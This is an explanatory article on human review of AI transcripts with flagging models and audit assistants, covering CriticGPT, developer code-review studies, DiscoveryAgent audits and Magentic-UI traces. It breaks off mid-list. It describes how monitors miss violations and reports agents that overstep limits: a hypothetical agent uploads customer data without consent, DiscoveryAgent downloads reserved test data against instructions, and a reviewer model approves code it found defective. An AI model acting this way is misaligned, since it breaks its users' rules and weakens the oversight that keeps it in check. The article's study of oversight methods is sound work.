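# Model-assisted flagging in human review of long AI transcripts

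## How flagged review works and how its misses are counted

In model-assisted flagging, a language model reads the record of an AI system's conversation or work and marks passages that may break a written rule. A person then decides which marks are right. AI companies use the method to look for misconduct by their own models, and researchers use it to find faults in the tests they run. Much of the theory comes from medicine, where radiologists have worked for more than twenty years with software that marks suspicious spots on X-ray images.

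A transcript is a record of an AI system's activity. Many transcripts come from AI agents, which are language models that work through a task with tools such as a web browser or a command line. According to the UK AI Security Institute's *Transcript analysis for AI agent evaluations*, a transcript typically contains the task instruction, the agent's commentary, its tool calls and the results those tools return. It may also contain the model's written reasoning. A violation is conduct in the transcript that breaks the rule under review. A flag is the flagging model's mark on a possible violation, and a reviewer is the person who confirms or rejects flags.

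### Why nobody reads everything

Models read and write in tokens, word fragments that average about three-quarters of an English word. *Transect* (Pilditch, Voudouris and colleagues, 2026) examines one run in which an agent carried out a machine-learning research project and wrote the paper. The run generated almost 13 million tokens, 89% of them in work the agent delegated to helper agents. At 250 words a minute, one person would need about 650 hours, or sixteen working weeks, to read that, and code and tool output take longer to read than prose.

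That run is long even by current standards. The 1,170 research transcripts in *IdeaTrail* (2026) average about 79,000 tokens, or about four hours of reading each. At that length, the number of transcripts becomes the obstacle. Anthropic's *An alignment assessment of recent cybersecurity incidents* (2026) describes a search of roughly 481 million transcripts for signs that a model had reached the open internet. A first scan for traces such as public IP addresses narrowed these to 9.2 million, which Anthropic's model Claude reviewed. A person spending one minute on each of those would need more than seventy working years.

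Without flags, reviewers read only a sample of the transcripts. *Plans They Abandon, Reports They Author* (2026) summarises interviews with seventeen developers that describe oversight in practice as spot-checking and rules of thumb. *Seven simple steps for log analysis in AI systems* (2026) recommends choosing the sample carefully, for instance by picking runs that hit a limit or succeeded in suspiciously few steps. Sampling is a good way to learn what transcripts look like but a poor way to catch rare violations, since someone who reads a random 100 of 10,000 transcripts will on average come across 1% of the violating ones.

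A flagging model can cover every transcript, but reviewers then have to check for its mistakes. Pilditch and colleagues warn that a model used as a judge can overstate its confidence and make errors that are hard to verify, so evaluators replace the problem of unread transcripts with that of claims they cannot check.

### One transcript from rule to decision

In a hypothetical case, a company lets an agent reconcile its invoices under a written rule that the agent must not send customer data outside the company's systems unless the user has agreed. The transcript has 212 messages, and the flagging model returns two flags.

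The first flag points to message 141 and quotes the agent as saying, "The local converter fails, so I'll use an online one." The stated reason is that the agent uploaded a customer file to a public website without asking. The reviewer opens message 141 and checks in the preceding tool results that the file contained customer addresses. The reviewer then looks for earlier permission from the user, finds none, and confirms the flag.

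The second flag points to message 63, where the agent emailed account balances to an outside accountant. The reviewer finds that the user asked for exactly this in message 4 and rejects the flag. If the reviewer had trusted the flag's quotation and reason and confirmed the flag, that would have been a commission error, which means accepting a wrong flag or verdict.

At message 188, the agent pasted three customers' names and debts into a public search engine. The flagging model did not flag that message. A reviewer who passes over it because it has no flag makes an omission error.

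Both errors are forms of automation bias, in which a person relies on a machine's output instead of checking for themselves, and so repeats its mistakes. Alberdi, Strigini and colleagues, in *Why Are People's Decisions Sometimes Worse with Computer Support?*, describe the standard example of an omission error, in which an operator does not react to a dangerous situation because the computer raised no alarm. They are wary of the usual term, "over-reliance", because it suggests a cause that may be wrong, and training designed around the wrong cause will not fix the problem.

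### Three ways to arrange the work

Whether a reviewer finds message 188 depends heavily on what they read and when the flags appear. Radiologists have established names for the options, which *The Future of Breast Cancer Diagnosis in Japan with AI and Ultrasonography* (Fujioka, Tsukada and colleagues, 2024) sets out. Its evidence applies only indirectly to transcripts, but transcript reviewers can use the same arrangements.

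The arrangement that takes the least reading is for the reviewer to see only the flagged passages. Radiologists call this using the machine as "first reader". The reviewer then misses message 188, unless it is close to something the model did flag. Fujioka and colleagues expect this arrangement to save a lot of time if the software is very good. A guide from the European Society of Thoracic Imaging, *Implementation of artificial intelligence in thoracic imaging*, noted that no such system was yet licensed for clinical use. AI companies face no comparable licensing rule for their transcripts, and they have so many that they have little choice but to filter them automatically. For example, the monitoring system in OpenAI's *How we detect frontier model misalignment* (2026) has four automated layers ahead of the human response.

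A reviewer can also read the whole transcript with the flags visible from the start, which makes the machine a "concurrent reader". In *Automated Transcript Analysis for Detecting Flaws in Agentic Benchmarks*, Mohl, Gardner-Challis and colleagues (2026) let their graders see the flagging models' output while grading the final set of transcripts. This arrangement puts message 188 in front of the reviewer, who may still skim unflagged passages.

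Review takes the most time when the reviewer reads the transcript first and sees the flags only afterwards, with the machine as "second reader". Strigini, Povyakalo and Alberdi (2003), in *Human-machine diversity in the use of computerised advisory systems*, judged that this order better protects the reader's own conclusion from the machine's influence, but doubted that readers stick to it when they are only instructed to. Transcript review software can enforce the order by withholding the flags until the reviewer has submitted their own findings.

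Second reading, in which the reviewer reads unaided before seeing the flags, adds a second round of work. *The impact of trained radiographers as concurrent readers on performance*, a study from a British lung-cancer screening trial, suggests that the two rounds may be why radiologists have been slow to take up marking software. The European guide cites several studies of chest scans in which concurrent reading took less time than second reading but performance was slightly worse. The trade-off is much harder for transcripts than for scans, because reading first means reading four hours of text, or sixteen weeks of it. An organisation can do that only for a small selection of transcripts.

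### Team recall

Recall is the share of all real violations that somebody or something finds; medical papers call it sensitivity. A flagging model has a recall, and so does a reviewer working alone. What an organisation wants to know is team recall, the recall of the two together, which three quantities determine:

- *f*, the flagging model's recall;
- *c*, the chance that the reviewer confirms a flag that is right;
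- *u*, the chance that the reviewer finds a violation that the model did not flag.

Every violation is either flagged or unflagged. The flagged ones make up a share *f* of the total, and the reviewer confirms a share *c* of those, which contributes *f·c*. The unflagged ones make up 1 − *f*, and the reviewer finds a share *u* of them, which contributes (1 − *f*)·*u*. So

team recall = *f·c* + (1 − *f*)·*u*

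Strigini and colleagues wrote the same relation in terms of misses. The probability that the reader misses a cancer is the probability of a miss when the software succeeds, weighted by how often it succeeds, plus the probability of a miss when the software fails, weighted by how often it fails. Subtracting this probability from one gives the formula above.

Suppose a reviewer without any flags finds 40% of violations. The other numbers in the table are equally illustrative.

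| Flagging model's recall (*f*) | True flags confirmed (*c*) | Unflagged violations found (*u*) | Team recall |
|---|---|---|---|
| no flags | – | – | 0.40 |
| 0.7 | 0.9 | 0.4 | 0.75 |
| 0.7 | 0.9 | 0.1 | 0.66 |
| 0.4 | 0.9 | 0 | 0.36 |

In the second row, if there are 100 violations, the model flags 70 and the reviewer confirms 63 of them, then finds 12 of the 30 that the model missed. If the flags make the reviewer search less, so that *u* drops to 0.1, the 12 become 3. The fall in *u* is easy to overlook because the team still finds far more violations than the unaided reviewer would. The bottom row shows the dangerous case, in which a mediocre flagging model and a reviewer who reads only flags find fewer violations together than the reviewer would have found alone, although the work may feel productive.

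Even if a better model raises *f* to 1, team recall only reaches *c*, because the reviewer can still reject correct flags. Each gain in *f* raises team recall by that gain multiplied by *c* − *u*, as long as the reviewer's habits don't change. But they may change. Strigini and colleagues thought that readers might become less attentive as they came to see the software as more dependable, though they added that cancers are so rare in screening that readers might never notice an improvement. With the numbers above, if *f* rises from 0.7 to 0.8 while *u* falls from 0.4 to 0.1, team recall drops from 0.75 to 0.74.

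### Why unflagged violations are harder to find

The model and the reviewer will often miss the same violations, because some violations are hard for everybody. So *u* can be lower than the reviewer's unaided recall even without automation bias, and a shortfall could be blamed on that bias alone only if the two missed violations independently of each other.

In a hypothetical set of 100 violations, half are plain and half are subtle. The reviewer alone finds 70% of the plain ones and 10% of the subtle ones, for the same average of 0.40 as before. The flagging model finds 90% and 50%, an average of 0.70. It leaves 5 plain and 25 subtle violations unflagged, and a reviewer who searches as hard as before will find 6 of those 30. So *u* is 0.2, and team recall, with *c* still at 0.9, is 0.69 instead of 0.75. A low *u* therefore isn't enough to show that flags have made a reviewer careless. To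 show that, an experiment has to compare the reviewer's results on the same violations with and without flags on display.

Averages can also mislead about where to improve the model. Strigini and colleagues used invented but realistic numbers to show this, with 90% of cancers easy to detect and 10% difficult. The reader missed 14% of the easy cancers when the software had marked them and 18% when it had not, so the marks made little difference. For the difficult cancers, the figures were 40% and 90%. Cutting the software's misses on easy cancers tenfold lowered the overall miss rate from 18.9% to 18.7%, while the same cut on difficult cancers lowered it to 17.1%. A flagging model is useful mainly for catching violations that a reviewer would otherwise overlook, and high average recall on the obvious ones adds little.

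*u* is also the hardest of the three quantities to measure, because nobody has a list of the unflagged violations. Experimenters can insert planted violations to measure detection. On real transcripts, an organisation can sample the unflagged remainder, everything the model left unmarked, and estimate its elusion rate, the share that contains violations.

### What rarity does to the flags

Recall does not account for false flags, but precision and specificity do. Precision is the share of flags that are real violations, and specificity is the share of clean transcripts that the model does not flag. The relationship between the two depends on prevalence, the share of transcripts that contain a violation.

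In a set of 10,000 transcripts with a prevalence of 2%, 200 contain a violation and 9,800 are clean. Suppose the flagging model has a recall of 0.70 and a specificity of 0.84, as Mohl and colleagues measured for one of their models. It flags 140 of the violating transcripts and 1,568 of the clean ones, or 16%. Precision is 140 out of 1,708, or about 8%, so the reviewer rejects about eleven flags for every one confirmed. At five minutes a flag, the review takes 142 hours, including 131 spent on false flags. At a prevalence of 20%, the same model would have a precision of 52%.

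So when violations are rare, the arrangement is workable only if specificity is high. Raising it to 0.99 in this example cuts the false flags from 1,568 to 98. Loosening the model's threshold so that it flags more will usually raise *f* and lower specificity. The extra false flags may also lower *c*, offsetting some of the intended gain in recall, because a reviewer who has just rejected eleven flags in a row may be quick to reject the twelfth. Strigini and colleagues considered the extreme case, in which readers come to mistrust the software and ignore all its marks.

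Because violations are rare, researchers usually test reviewers on collections with many more violations than they would see in real work. The US FDA's *Clinical Performance Assessment* (2022), a guidance document for makers of radiology software, allows such enriched collections but cautions that they will probably change how image readers perform. Values of *c* and *u* measured when half the transcripts contain a violation may therefore be too high or too low for real work in which one in fifty does.

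## Code review with CriticGPT's comments

Code is convenient for measuring how flags affect reviewers, because an experimenter can plant a bug and check whether the reviewer reports it. OpenAI ran the founding experiment in 2024 with CriticGPT, a language model that comments on code written by ChatGPT. The code is much shorter than an agent's transcript, but the reviewer and the model divide the work in the same way. CriticGPT is the flagging model, its comments are the flags, and bugs take the place of violations.

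OpenAI trains ChatGPT partly by reinforcement learning from human feedback, in which paid contractors rate the model's answers and training makes highly rated kinds of answer more likely. A contractor who overlooks a bug therefore rewards the model for producing it, which gave OpenAI a practical reason to build CriticGPT.

### An earlier test on summaries

Two years earlier, Saunders, Yeh and colleagues had tried the idea on ordinary text in *Self-critiquing models for assisting human evaluators* (2022). They trained a language model on human examples to criticise short summaries of stories and articles. They then gave labellers, the people who produce and rate training data, a summary and its source passage of roughly 2,000 to 3,800 tokens, and asked for as many criticisms as possible. In the assisted condition, the labellers also saw up to eight of the model's criticisms and could adopt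 any with a click. They listed about 50% more criticisms with this help.

To check whether labellers' lists were longer only because they had accepted bad criticisms, Saunders and colleagues had people write misleading summaries, each with a deliberate flaw that was hard to spot. Labellers found 45% of these flaws with assistance and 27% without. The writers of the misleading summaries also judged the other criticisms, and considered 71% of them valid in the assisted condition and 73% in the unassisted one. Assistance therefore raised the number of valid criticisms per summary from 0.62 to 0.96 with almost no loss of precision.

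The labellers' own searching is harder to judge. They adopted about as many of the model's criticisms as unaided labellers found in total. By subtraction, they wrote only about half as many of their own as the unaided labellers did. Part of that drop is harmless, since labellers didn't need to retype points the model had already made. But the researchers had told everyone to read only as much of the passage as they needed, and labellers who already had a list of flaws may have felt less need to read.

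### How OpenAI trained CriticGPT

CriticGPT belongs to the GPT-4 family of models. It takes a question and ChatGPT's answer, and returns a critique that quotes parts of the answer and comments on each. *LLM Critics Help Catch LLM Bugs* (McAleese, Pokorny and colleagues, 2024) gives the example of a program that should open files only inside one folder. The program checks whether the file's path starts with the folder's name. CriticGPT points out that a user could get round the check by giving another folder a similar name.

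Most of the training data came from bugs that contractors planted in ChatGPT's answers. They inserted subtle errors and described each one as if they had caught it in code review. The researchers asked for bugs that an existing critic missed in at least one of three attempts, but did not strictly enforce this. Each contractor then ranked four critiques of the altered program, three from models and one assembled from the contractor's own descriptions of the bugs.

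OpenAI used the rankings to train a reward model, which predicts how highly a contractor would rate a critique. It then used reinforcement learning to train CriticGPT to write critiques that score well on the reward model.

Planting bugs made the contractors' rankings of critiques more reliable. Contractors often disagreed about which critique of an ordinary answer was better, but they agreed much more when they had a description of a known bug. Critics trained without any altered code performed far worse in automated tests. But contractors plant some kinds of bug more often than others, and McAleese and colleagues found that CriticGPT learned to leave out many types of error that were rare among the planted ones. A flagging model trained this way will miss some kinds of error, and a test on similar planted bugs will not show which.

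### Trading completeness against false comments

A critique with more comments is more likely to include the real bug, but also more likely to include a trivial complaint or a problem that does not exist. McAleese and colleagues compare this to the trade-off between recall and precision. They controlled it with a search procedure that runs after training, so OpenAI can change the balance without retraining the model.

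The search forces CriticGPT to start a critique by quoting part of the answer, and samples four ways of continuing. It keeps the two that the reward model scores highest, forces each to go on with another quotation and comment, and again samples four continuations of each. After four rounds there are 28 candidate critiques. The procedure picks the one with the highest value of

reward score + *λ* × number of quoted passages

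where *λ* sets how much an extra comment is worth. Suppose one candidate has two comments and a reward score of 1.0, and another has five comments and a score of 0.4. With *λ* at 0.1 the short critique wins by 1.2 to 0.9, and with *λ* at 0.3 the long one wins by 1.9 to 1.6. The four settings in the experiments gave critiques with two, three, four and five comments on average, and the standard version of CriticGPT has four.

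McAleese and colleagues did not know which setting would most improve the contractors' ratings. To find out, they would have had to collect a new set of training data at each setting, which they considered too expensive.

### What contractors did with the comments

The reviewers in the main experiment were contractors who help train ChatGPT. They reported a median of five years' experience with Python and took a median of about 50 minutes to review each answer. They could run the code and consult manuals. In the assisted condition, the review form already contained CriticGPT's comments when the contractor opened it, which radiologists would call concurrent reading. The contractor could keep, edit or delete these comments and add new ones. Other contractors then compared the finished critiques without knowing whether a person, a model or both had written them.

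Contractors assisted by CriticGPT wrote substantially more comprehensive critiques than unassisted contractors, meaning that they left out fewer clear and serious problems. They also made fewer false or trivial complaints than CriticGPT alone, but more than unassisted contractors. Their critiques were no more comprehensive than CriticGPT's own, so the human contribution was mainly to remove bad comments. On naturally occurring bugs, judges preferred CriticGPT's critique to an unassisted person's in 63% of comparisons, and an assisted person's critique to an unassisted person's in 60%.

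The editing records fit this, since contractors often deleted comments and seldom added any. In the team-recall formula, the model's recall *f* accounted for most of the team's recall, and *u*, the chance of finding an unflagged bug, was probably low.

The comprehensiveness ratings can't show how low it is. Suppose the model flags 70 of 100 bugs. A team that confirms all 70 and finds nothing else has the same recall as the model, and so does a team that wrongly deletes five correct comments and finds five of the 30 unflagged bugs. Only the second team finds bugs the model missed, and to tell the two apart an experimenter has to count correct deletions, wrong deletions and additions separately.

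A low *u* need not come from carelessness either, since even unassisted contractors caught far fewer of the planted bugs than CriticGPT did. McAleese and colleagues attribute this first to the contractors' shorter reviews, then to gaps in their knowledge of particular programming libraries, and then to the difficulty of the bugs.

### Rechecking answers rated "flawless"

OpenAI also ran CriticGPT, without the added search, on a large set of ChatGPT training answers that a contractor had rated "flawless". Most of these answers contained no code. When CriticGPT reported a problem, another contractor reviewed the answer with the critique shown. In 24% of these cases, the contractor agreed that the critique had identified a problem that substantially lowered the answer's rating. Separately, second contractors reread "flawless" answers without critiques and gave them similarly low ratings only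 6% of the time.

The 24% applies only to answers in which the critic reported a problem, while the 6% applies to "flawless" answers in general, so the difference doesn't necessarily mean that the critic quadrupled the number of bad answers found. Out of 1,000 "flawless" answers, contractors rereading all of them without the critic would downgrade about 60. Contractors who read only the answers in which the critic reported problems would downgrade 24 if there were 100 of those, 60 if there were 250, and 120 if there were 500. With 250, they would find as many bad answers as the unaided readers while doing a quarter of the reading.

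The comparison shows that reviewing flagged answers was a better use of contractors' time than reviewing unselected ones, but it does not measure the gain in recall. The fourfold ratio is also approximate, because contractors shown a plausible but false critique may accept it, and unaided second readers will miss some real problems.

### Short answers and hard bugs

The answers in CriticGPT's training data averaged between about 310 and 400 tokens, and 95% of them were shorter than roughly 660. The research transcripts in *IdeaTrail* are about 200 times as long. At a rate of 50 minutes per 400 tokens, a contractor would need about four working weeks to review one of those transcripts. When OpenAI announced CriticGPT, it acknowledged that supervising future agents would require methods for long and complex tasks. Researchers have since tested an audit assistant on longer agent records.

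McAleese and colleagues also left out bugs spread over many parts of a program. CriticGPT attaches each comment to one quoted passage, which suits an error on one line. In a transcript, an agent might read a password at message 20 and paste it into a public page at message 150. A reviewer who sees only message 150 may not recognise the string as a password.

CriticGPT's predecessors also failed on the hardest code the team tried. Contractors had 20 minutes to decide which of two solutions to a competitive programming problem was correct, without running either. An early critic the same size as GPT-4 made no significant difference to their accuracy because it could not spot the bugs. It produced only one critique per solution, whereas the researchers had sampled many solutions to find errors subtle enough to fool people. They suspected that this difference in compute explained the failure.

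### Professional developers given ChatGPT's review

CriticGPT had higher recall than the people it assisted. Tufano, Martin-Lopez and colleagues (2024), in *Deep Learning-based Code Reviews*, tested a less favourable case, in which the model finds slightly fewer problems than its reviewers. They planted 48 problems in twelve small programs, ranging from logic errors to duplicated code and misleading documentation. Their 29 participants, nearly all working developers, completed 72 reviews. A third of the reviews started from nothing, a third from a review by ChatGPT (running GPT-4), and a third from a complete list of the planted problems, which the researchers had written themselves but presented as automated.

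| | No review supplied | ChatGPT's review | Complete review |
|---|---|---|---|
| Problems listed in the supplied review (mean) | – | 8.8 | 4.0 |
| Supplied problems that developers kept (mean) | – | 7.1 | 4.0 |
| Problems in the final review (mean) | 7.7 | 11.8 | 9.6 |
| Planted problems in the final review | 50% (median) | 50% (median) | usually 100% |
| Time taken (mean) | 42 minutes | 56 minutes | 57 minutes |

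Developers who started from ChatGPT's review reported more problems overall but no more of the planted ones, which were also the most serious. Two outside developers rated the severity of every problem from 1 to 3. The planted problems averaged 2.2, the others that people had found unaided averaged 1.8, and the others that ChatGPT had found averaged 1.6. Reviews written with ChatGPT's help were therefore longer mostly because of minor points.

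ChatGPT's reviews listed 42% of the planted problems on average, and the developers who received them added very little. If *f* is 0.42 and developers kept every correct comment, a team recall of 0.50 implies that *u* was about 0.14, meaning developers found about 14% of the problems the reviews missed. Unaided developers found half of the planted problems. The calculation is rough because it mixes an average with a median, but the gap between 0.14 and 0.50 is large.

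Tufano and colleagues attribute the gap to reviewers concentrating on the places where ChatGPT had commented and searching less elsewhere. Together, the unaided reviews contained comments on 484 different lines of code, compared with 371 for the reviews that began with ChatGPT's. The assisted developers also found fewer problems beyond those ChatGPT had raised, an average of 4.7 per review compared with 7.7 in unaided reviews.

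Both figures overstate the effect. Everyone who reviewed a given program with ChatGPT's help started from the same comments and kept most of them, so their reviews would overlap even if each person had searched every line. They also had no reason to write down a problem that was already on the list. And the planted problems that ChatGPT missed may have been the harder ones. Narrowed attention is still the more natural explanation, because the assisted developers kept adding their own comments and hardly any of these were about a planted problem.

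Tufano and colleagues estimated that the odds of finding a planted problem were almost exactly the same with and without ChatGPT's review, but the margin of error runs from about half the odds to about double. The experiment was small, and they warn that it may have had too few participants and call for replications. They also used GPT-4, which is far weaker than the models that developers use now, and prompted it with a single sentence.

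The complete review gives some idea of what a much better model would do. Developers kept almost all of its comments, so they found nearly all the planted problems. But they saved no time, because they still had to understand each comment and check it against the code. This condition also included no false comments, so it could not show whether developers would have caught them. With ChatGPT's real reviews, developers kept 89% of the comments on average, including some that hardly described a problem.

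Visible comments can also help reviewers find specific types of bug that they would otherwise have overlooked, according to Tufano and colleagues' summary of *Primers or Reminders?* by Spadini, Çalikli and Bacchelli. The paper reports a controlled experiment with 85 developers on the effect of comments left by earlier human reviewers. This evidence is indirect, but it suggests that a flag on one violation could remind a transcript reviewer to look for others of the same type.

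Tufano and colleagues recommend second reading, in which the developer sees the automated review only after finishing a manual one. They concede that this will not save time, and saving time is the reason many companies want automated review.

### Automated code review since 2025

Newer research has mostly examined how developers respond to automated comments, and has much less often measured how many bugs they find with them. *(When) Should a Software Factory be Lights-off?* (October 2026) still bases its warning against over-trusting such reviews largely on Tufano and colleagues' result. It adds an industrial study of 4,335 proposed code changes. In that study, developers acted on many of the comments but complained that some were faulty or irrelevant, and changes took longer to close on average.

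OpenAI moved away from CriticGPT. Trębacz, Arnesen and colleagues (2025), in *A Practical Approach to Verifying Code at Scale*, describe a successor that reviews every proposed code change inside the company. They write that CriticGPT was built for simpler tasks and was unsuitable for practical use. The newer reviewer can look through the whole codebase and run programs, which helped it catch more critical problems and raise fewer false alarms.

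The team deliberately gave up some recall for precision, on the grounds that developers stop using a noisy tool. A developer interviewed for *Level Up! AI-Driven Challenges and Adaptations to Code Review Practices* (2026) described exactly that, saying that people ignored an early review bot because it was "super noisy". Trębacz and colleagues judge each possible comment by its expected value:

value = P(correct) × cost saved − cost of checking − P(wrong) × cost of a false alarm

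Suppose checking a comment takes five minutes and a false alarm wastes another ten. If a real finding saves an hour, the comment is worth making when it has more than about a 21% chance of being right. If a real finding saves 20 hours, the threshold drops to just over 1%. The rule therefore favours high precision for everyday bugs, but it can justify flagging a rare and very harmful violation even when the flag is almost certainly wrong. Trębacz and colleagues apply the same reasoning to training, where an automated checker can be oversensitive because no person has to read its false alarms.

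Developers at OpenAI change their code in response to 52.7% of the new reviewer's comments. The rate appears to be lower elsewhere. *Go Home Copilot, You're Drunk* (2026) cites research in which roughly 60–70% of comments from language models remained unresolved. Neither figure measures precision, because developers sometimes ignore a correct comment. In a talk also titled *A Practical Approach to Verifying Code at Scale*, Trębacz recalled several occasions of dismissing a comment as wrong and discovering only after an hour of close study that it was right. Few people with a busy review queue will spend that hour, which lowers *c*.

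Recall is even harder to establish from a deployed system. Trębacz and colleagues tested how many known problems the reviewer could find with less computing time, but their list contained only problems that people had already confirmed, so a bug that neither the model nor any developer had noticed could not count as a miss. They report that fewer accepted changes now need bug fixes afterwards, although other improvements in the same period could have contributed. The reviewer also uses the same underlying model that writes code, so it may tend to miss the kinds of mistake that model makes. The team monitors this by comparing the reviewer's performance on human-written and AI-written code, and has so far found it similarly effective on both.

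A model can also describe a bug and then approve the code anyway. *How Much Effort Does an AI Code Reviewer Need?* (2026) reports tests of Anthropic's Claude 5.5 models on code changes that looked plausible but were wrong. At one setting, the Haiku model approved 28 wrong changes after naming the defect in 16 of them. It may have treated the behaviour in question as outside the task's requirements. If people see only the changes that the model rejects, they will miss those 16 defects.

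Trębacz said that some people at OpenAI had begun to treat a clean automated review as proof that code was safe to release. Developers elsewhere also worry about overreliance on AI. In the survey for *Level Up!*, 46% said they were often concerned that it would make reviews shallower. Respondents had found ways to cope with imprecise comments, poor presentation and irritated colleagues, but offered no strategy for overreliance.

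## Checking an agent's long record with an audit assistant or a trace summary

An agent's record is harder to check than a comment on code, which a developer can test by running the program. The record may contain thousands of steps, and the decisive evidence could be in any of them. People still do much of this checking. *Dependable Long-Horizon LLM Agents* (2026) cites a study of 86 agent systems in real use, 74% of which relied mainly on human evaluation.

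In 2026, a group led from Stanford University gave reviewers an assistant that searches an agent's record and answers questions about it. Reviewers with the assistant found many more planted errors than a comparison group did. The same year, a Microsoft Research team reorganised the record to make it easier to follow, but people using the new display were no better at spotting wrong answers and were more confident about the ones they missed.

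### A record built for searching

*DiscoveryAgent* (Queen, Ciucă and colleagues, 2026) describes a group of language-model agents that carries out long computational research projects. A director agent takes one hypothesis, sends requests to other agents that write code or search the literature, and reads the short reports they return. The requests that test one hypothesis make up a round, and a scientist can choose the next hypothesis between rounds.

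For every request, the system saves a checkpoint containing the agents' conversations, the intermediate results, the running report and the settings. It also keeps every version of the code, data and figures, labelled by round and request. A reviewer can therefore see what the agents had written and which files existed at any point in the project.

The audit agent is a language model with access to all this. Reviewers chat with it to ask, for example, why the agents ran an analysis or which code produced a result. In the experiment described below, it could read and search files but not change them or rerun the research. Another version can write and run new code in a separate folder to reproduce a result. When an audit agent reports a possible error, it acts as a flagging model.

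During the project, an audit agent found that DiscoveryAgent had downloaded the data reserved for testing its predictions, although the researchers had told it not to. The audit agent traced a set of stored predictions to the download and identified the round in which it happened. The team restored an earlier checkpoint, tightened the restrictions and ran the later rounds again. In a genetics project, an audit found that DiscoveryAgent had treated genes as related because their names began with the same letters, which undermined that round's conclusion. These cases show that audits can find serious faults in a long record, but not how many they miss.

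### Four reviewers with the audit agent and four without

To measure that, Queen and colleagues planted errors in a research paper that audit agents had written from a five-round run about predicting the effects of protein mutations. Language models proposed 75 changes that would misrepresent the work. The researchers removed the easy ones, the duplicates and those that were almost impossible to find in the time available. A language model wrote the remaining 36 into the paper.

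The researchers randomly split eight people into two groups of four. Everyone received the paper and the code and had a self-timed hour to look for errors as they would when reviewing for a conference. One group also had the checkpoints and the audit agent. The other group could search the code by keyword but could not use any AI tools.

| | Paper and code only | With checkpoints and audit agent |
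|---|---|---|
| Findings per reviewer (mean) | 5.25 | 8.25 |
| Different planted errors found per reviewer (mean) | 0.25 | 3.50 |
| Share of the 36 planted errors found per reviewer | 0.7% | 9.7% |
| Findings that matched a planted error | 1 of 21 | 14 of 33 |

A language model matched the findings to the planted errors without knowing which group each finding came from. It did this five times with almost identical results, so the scoring is unlikely to explain the difference.

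Queen and colleagues report that reviewers with the audit agent found 14 times as many valid errors as those without it. But the four reviewers without it found only one planted error between them, and if they had found two, the ratio would have been seven. The groups were also too small for strong statistical evidence. Eight people can be divided into two labelled groups of four in only 70 ways, so even if every reviewer in one group had beaten every reviewer in the other, a split that clean would happen by chance about once in 35 experiments. The audit group probably did have an advantage, but its size is very uncertain.

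The comparison also can't show where the advantage came from. The audit group had an AI tool and the research record, and the comparison group had neither. Some planted errors may have contradicted only the agents' logs, in which case the comparison group had no way to detect them. An ordinary coding assistant might have found many of the others from the code alone. To isolate the audit agent's effect, the researchers would have needed a group with the checkpoints but no AI, and another with the checkpoints and a general coding assistant.

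The experiment also did not test the audit agent alone on the same paper, so it does not show what the reviewers contributed. A reviewer could have asked the agent for a list of errors and copied it out. The values of *f*, *c* and *u* in the team-recall formula remain unknown.

Recall was low even with help. After an hour with the audit agent, the average reviewer had missed 32 or 33 of the 36 planted errors. The 14 matches out of 33 findings don't measure precision, because an agent-written paper may well contain real faults that nobody planted, and some of the other 19 findings may have identified them.

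### A reviewer who argued with a flag

In one session, the audit agent flagged a statistical inconsistency in the paper. The reviewer disagreed and pointed to a figure that supported the paper. The audit agent then distinguished between the quantities involved and withdrew its claim of a numerical error. If the reviewer had copied the flag into their findings, they would have made a commission error.

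Contractors reviewing CriticGPT's comments could keep, edit or delete them, but couldn't ask about them. Reviewers who can question an audit assistant can test a doubtful flag without working through all the evidence themselves. In one experiment, a reviewer asked an audit agent to check a paper's methods. The agent found that the numerical precision stated in the paper didn't match the code, and it cited the code and the research records as evidence. The reviewer included the finding.

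Withdrawing a flag when a reviewer objects is useful only if the audit agent also keeps flags that are correct. Language models sometimes defer to a confident user, and Queen and colleagues report no test of whether a mistaken objection would make the audit agent withdraw a correct flag. If it did, disputing flags could lower *c*, the chance that a reviewer confirms a correct one.

### Why auditors missed scattered evidence

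Queen and colleagues also ran a separate automated test without human reviewers. They took 50 claims from DiscoveryAgent's report on classifying stars and falsified 25 of them, for instance by inflating a number, deleting a caveat or describing a validation step that never happened. An auditor had to label each claim as supported, misrepresented or uncertain. The researchers repeated the test with five different selections of false claims. They also ran it on reports and records from two other systems, a research agent called Kosmos and a general coding agent.

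They scored the auditors by F1, which combines precision and recall:

F1 = 2 × precision × recall / (precision + recall)

F1 is high only when precision and recall are both high. With the strongest auditor, OpenAI's GPT-5.6 Sol, F1 was 0.965 for DiscoveryAgent's record and lower for the other two records. When the auditor had DiscoveryAgent's report but not its record, F1 fell to 0.268, so most of the false claims were not obvious from the report's wording.

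The large share of false claims raises the score. Half the claims were false, so an auditor that flagged all 50 claims would score 0.67. If precision and recall were both 0.965, the auditor would wrongly flag 3.5% of the true claims. If only 2% of claims were false, the same error rates would give a precision of about 36%.

The strong result also contrasts with the human experiment, where reviewers using an audit agent found a tenth of the planted errors. The tests used different papers and errors, so the numbers are not directly comparable. But the automated auditor had to give a verdict on each claim in a list, while the human reviewers had to decide what to ask. Working through a paper claim by claim may be a better way to use an audit agent than open-ended conversation.

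The errors that GPT-5.6 Sol missed in the other two systems' records suggest why the organisation of a record matters. One Kosmos claim put the share of stars with data in a particular colour band at 58.7%, when the true figure was 44.3%. Only three of six audits caught this, because the relevant summary referred to another file for the number instead of stating it. Five of nine audits caught a falsified error rate whose true value was in a computational notebook's output rather than the main results table.

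The coding agent originally warned in its report that it had used the same data both to choose a model and to evaluate it. When the researchers removed the warning, all three audits that examined the claim missed the change. The evidence was still there, but it was spread over separate experiments with nothing to link them, so an auditor could read each one and find nothing wrong.

Queen and colleagues conclude that DiscoveryAgent's checkpoints make related evidence easier to find. This is plausible, but they inferred it from the failures and didn't test it directly. The three systems had produced different reports, so the false claims differed too, though DiscoveryAgent's advantage remained after the researchers adjusted for each false claim's difficulty, as rated by other language models. A more direct test would store the same record in two ways and give both versions to the same auditor.

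### Microsoft's original trace and three shorter displays

In *Overseeing Agents Without Constant Oversight*, Grunde-McLaughlin, Mozannar and colleagues (2026) studied Magentic-UI, Microsoft's interface for an agent that uses a web browser, runs code and handles files. The trace, which is the part of the transcript that users see, shows the agent's plan, a description of each action, summaries of groups of actions, screenshots and the final answer.

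In the first of three studies, twelve employees of a large technology company ran several tasks at once. One task was to calculate a family's savings from buying annual passes to the Seattle Aquarium. Ten of the twelve attempts gave a wrong answer. In six of them, the agent could not find the youth price and used an estimate. Three of the six users noticed, but none of them got the right answer. Another user, who was ordering a pizza, believed a log entry that listed three items in the shopping cart when there were two. Participants complained that the trace was long and repetitive.

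For the second study, also with twelve people, the researchers made three shorter displays by hand:

- **Flowchart** showed the agent's main actions in order, as boxes joined by arrows.
- **Citation** gave a short written account of the answer and the process, with underlined phrases that opened the relevant screenshots.
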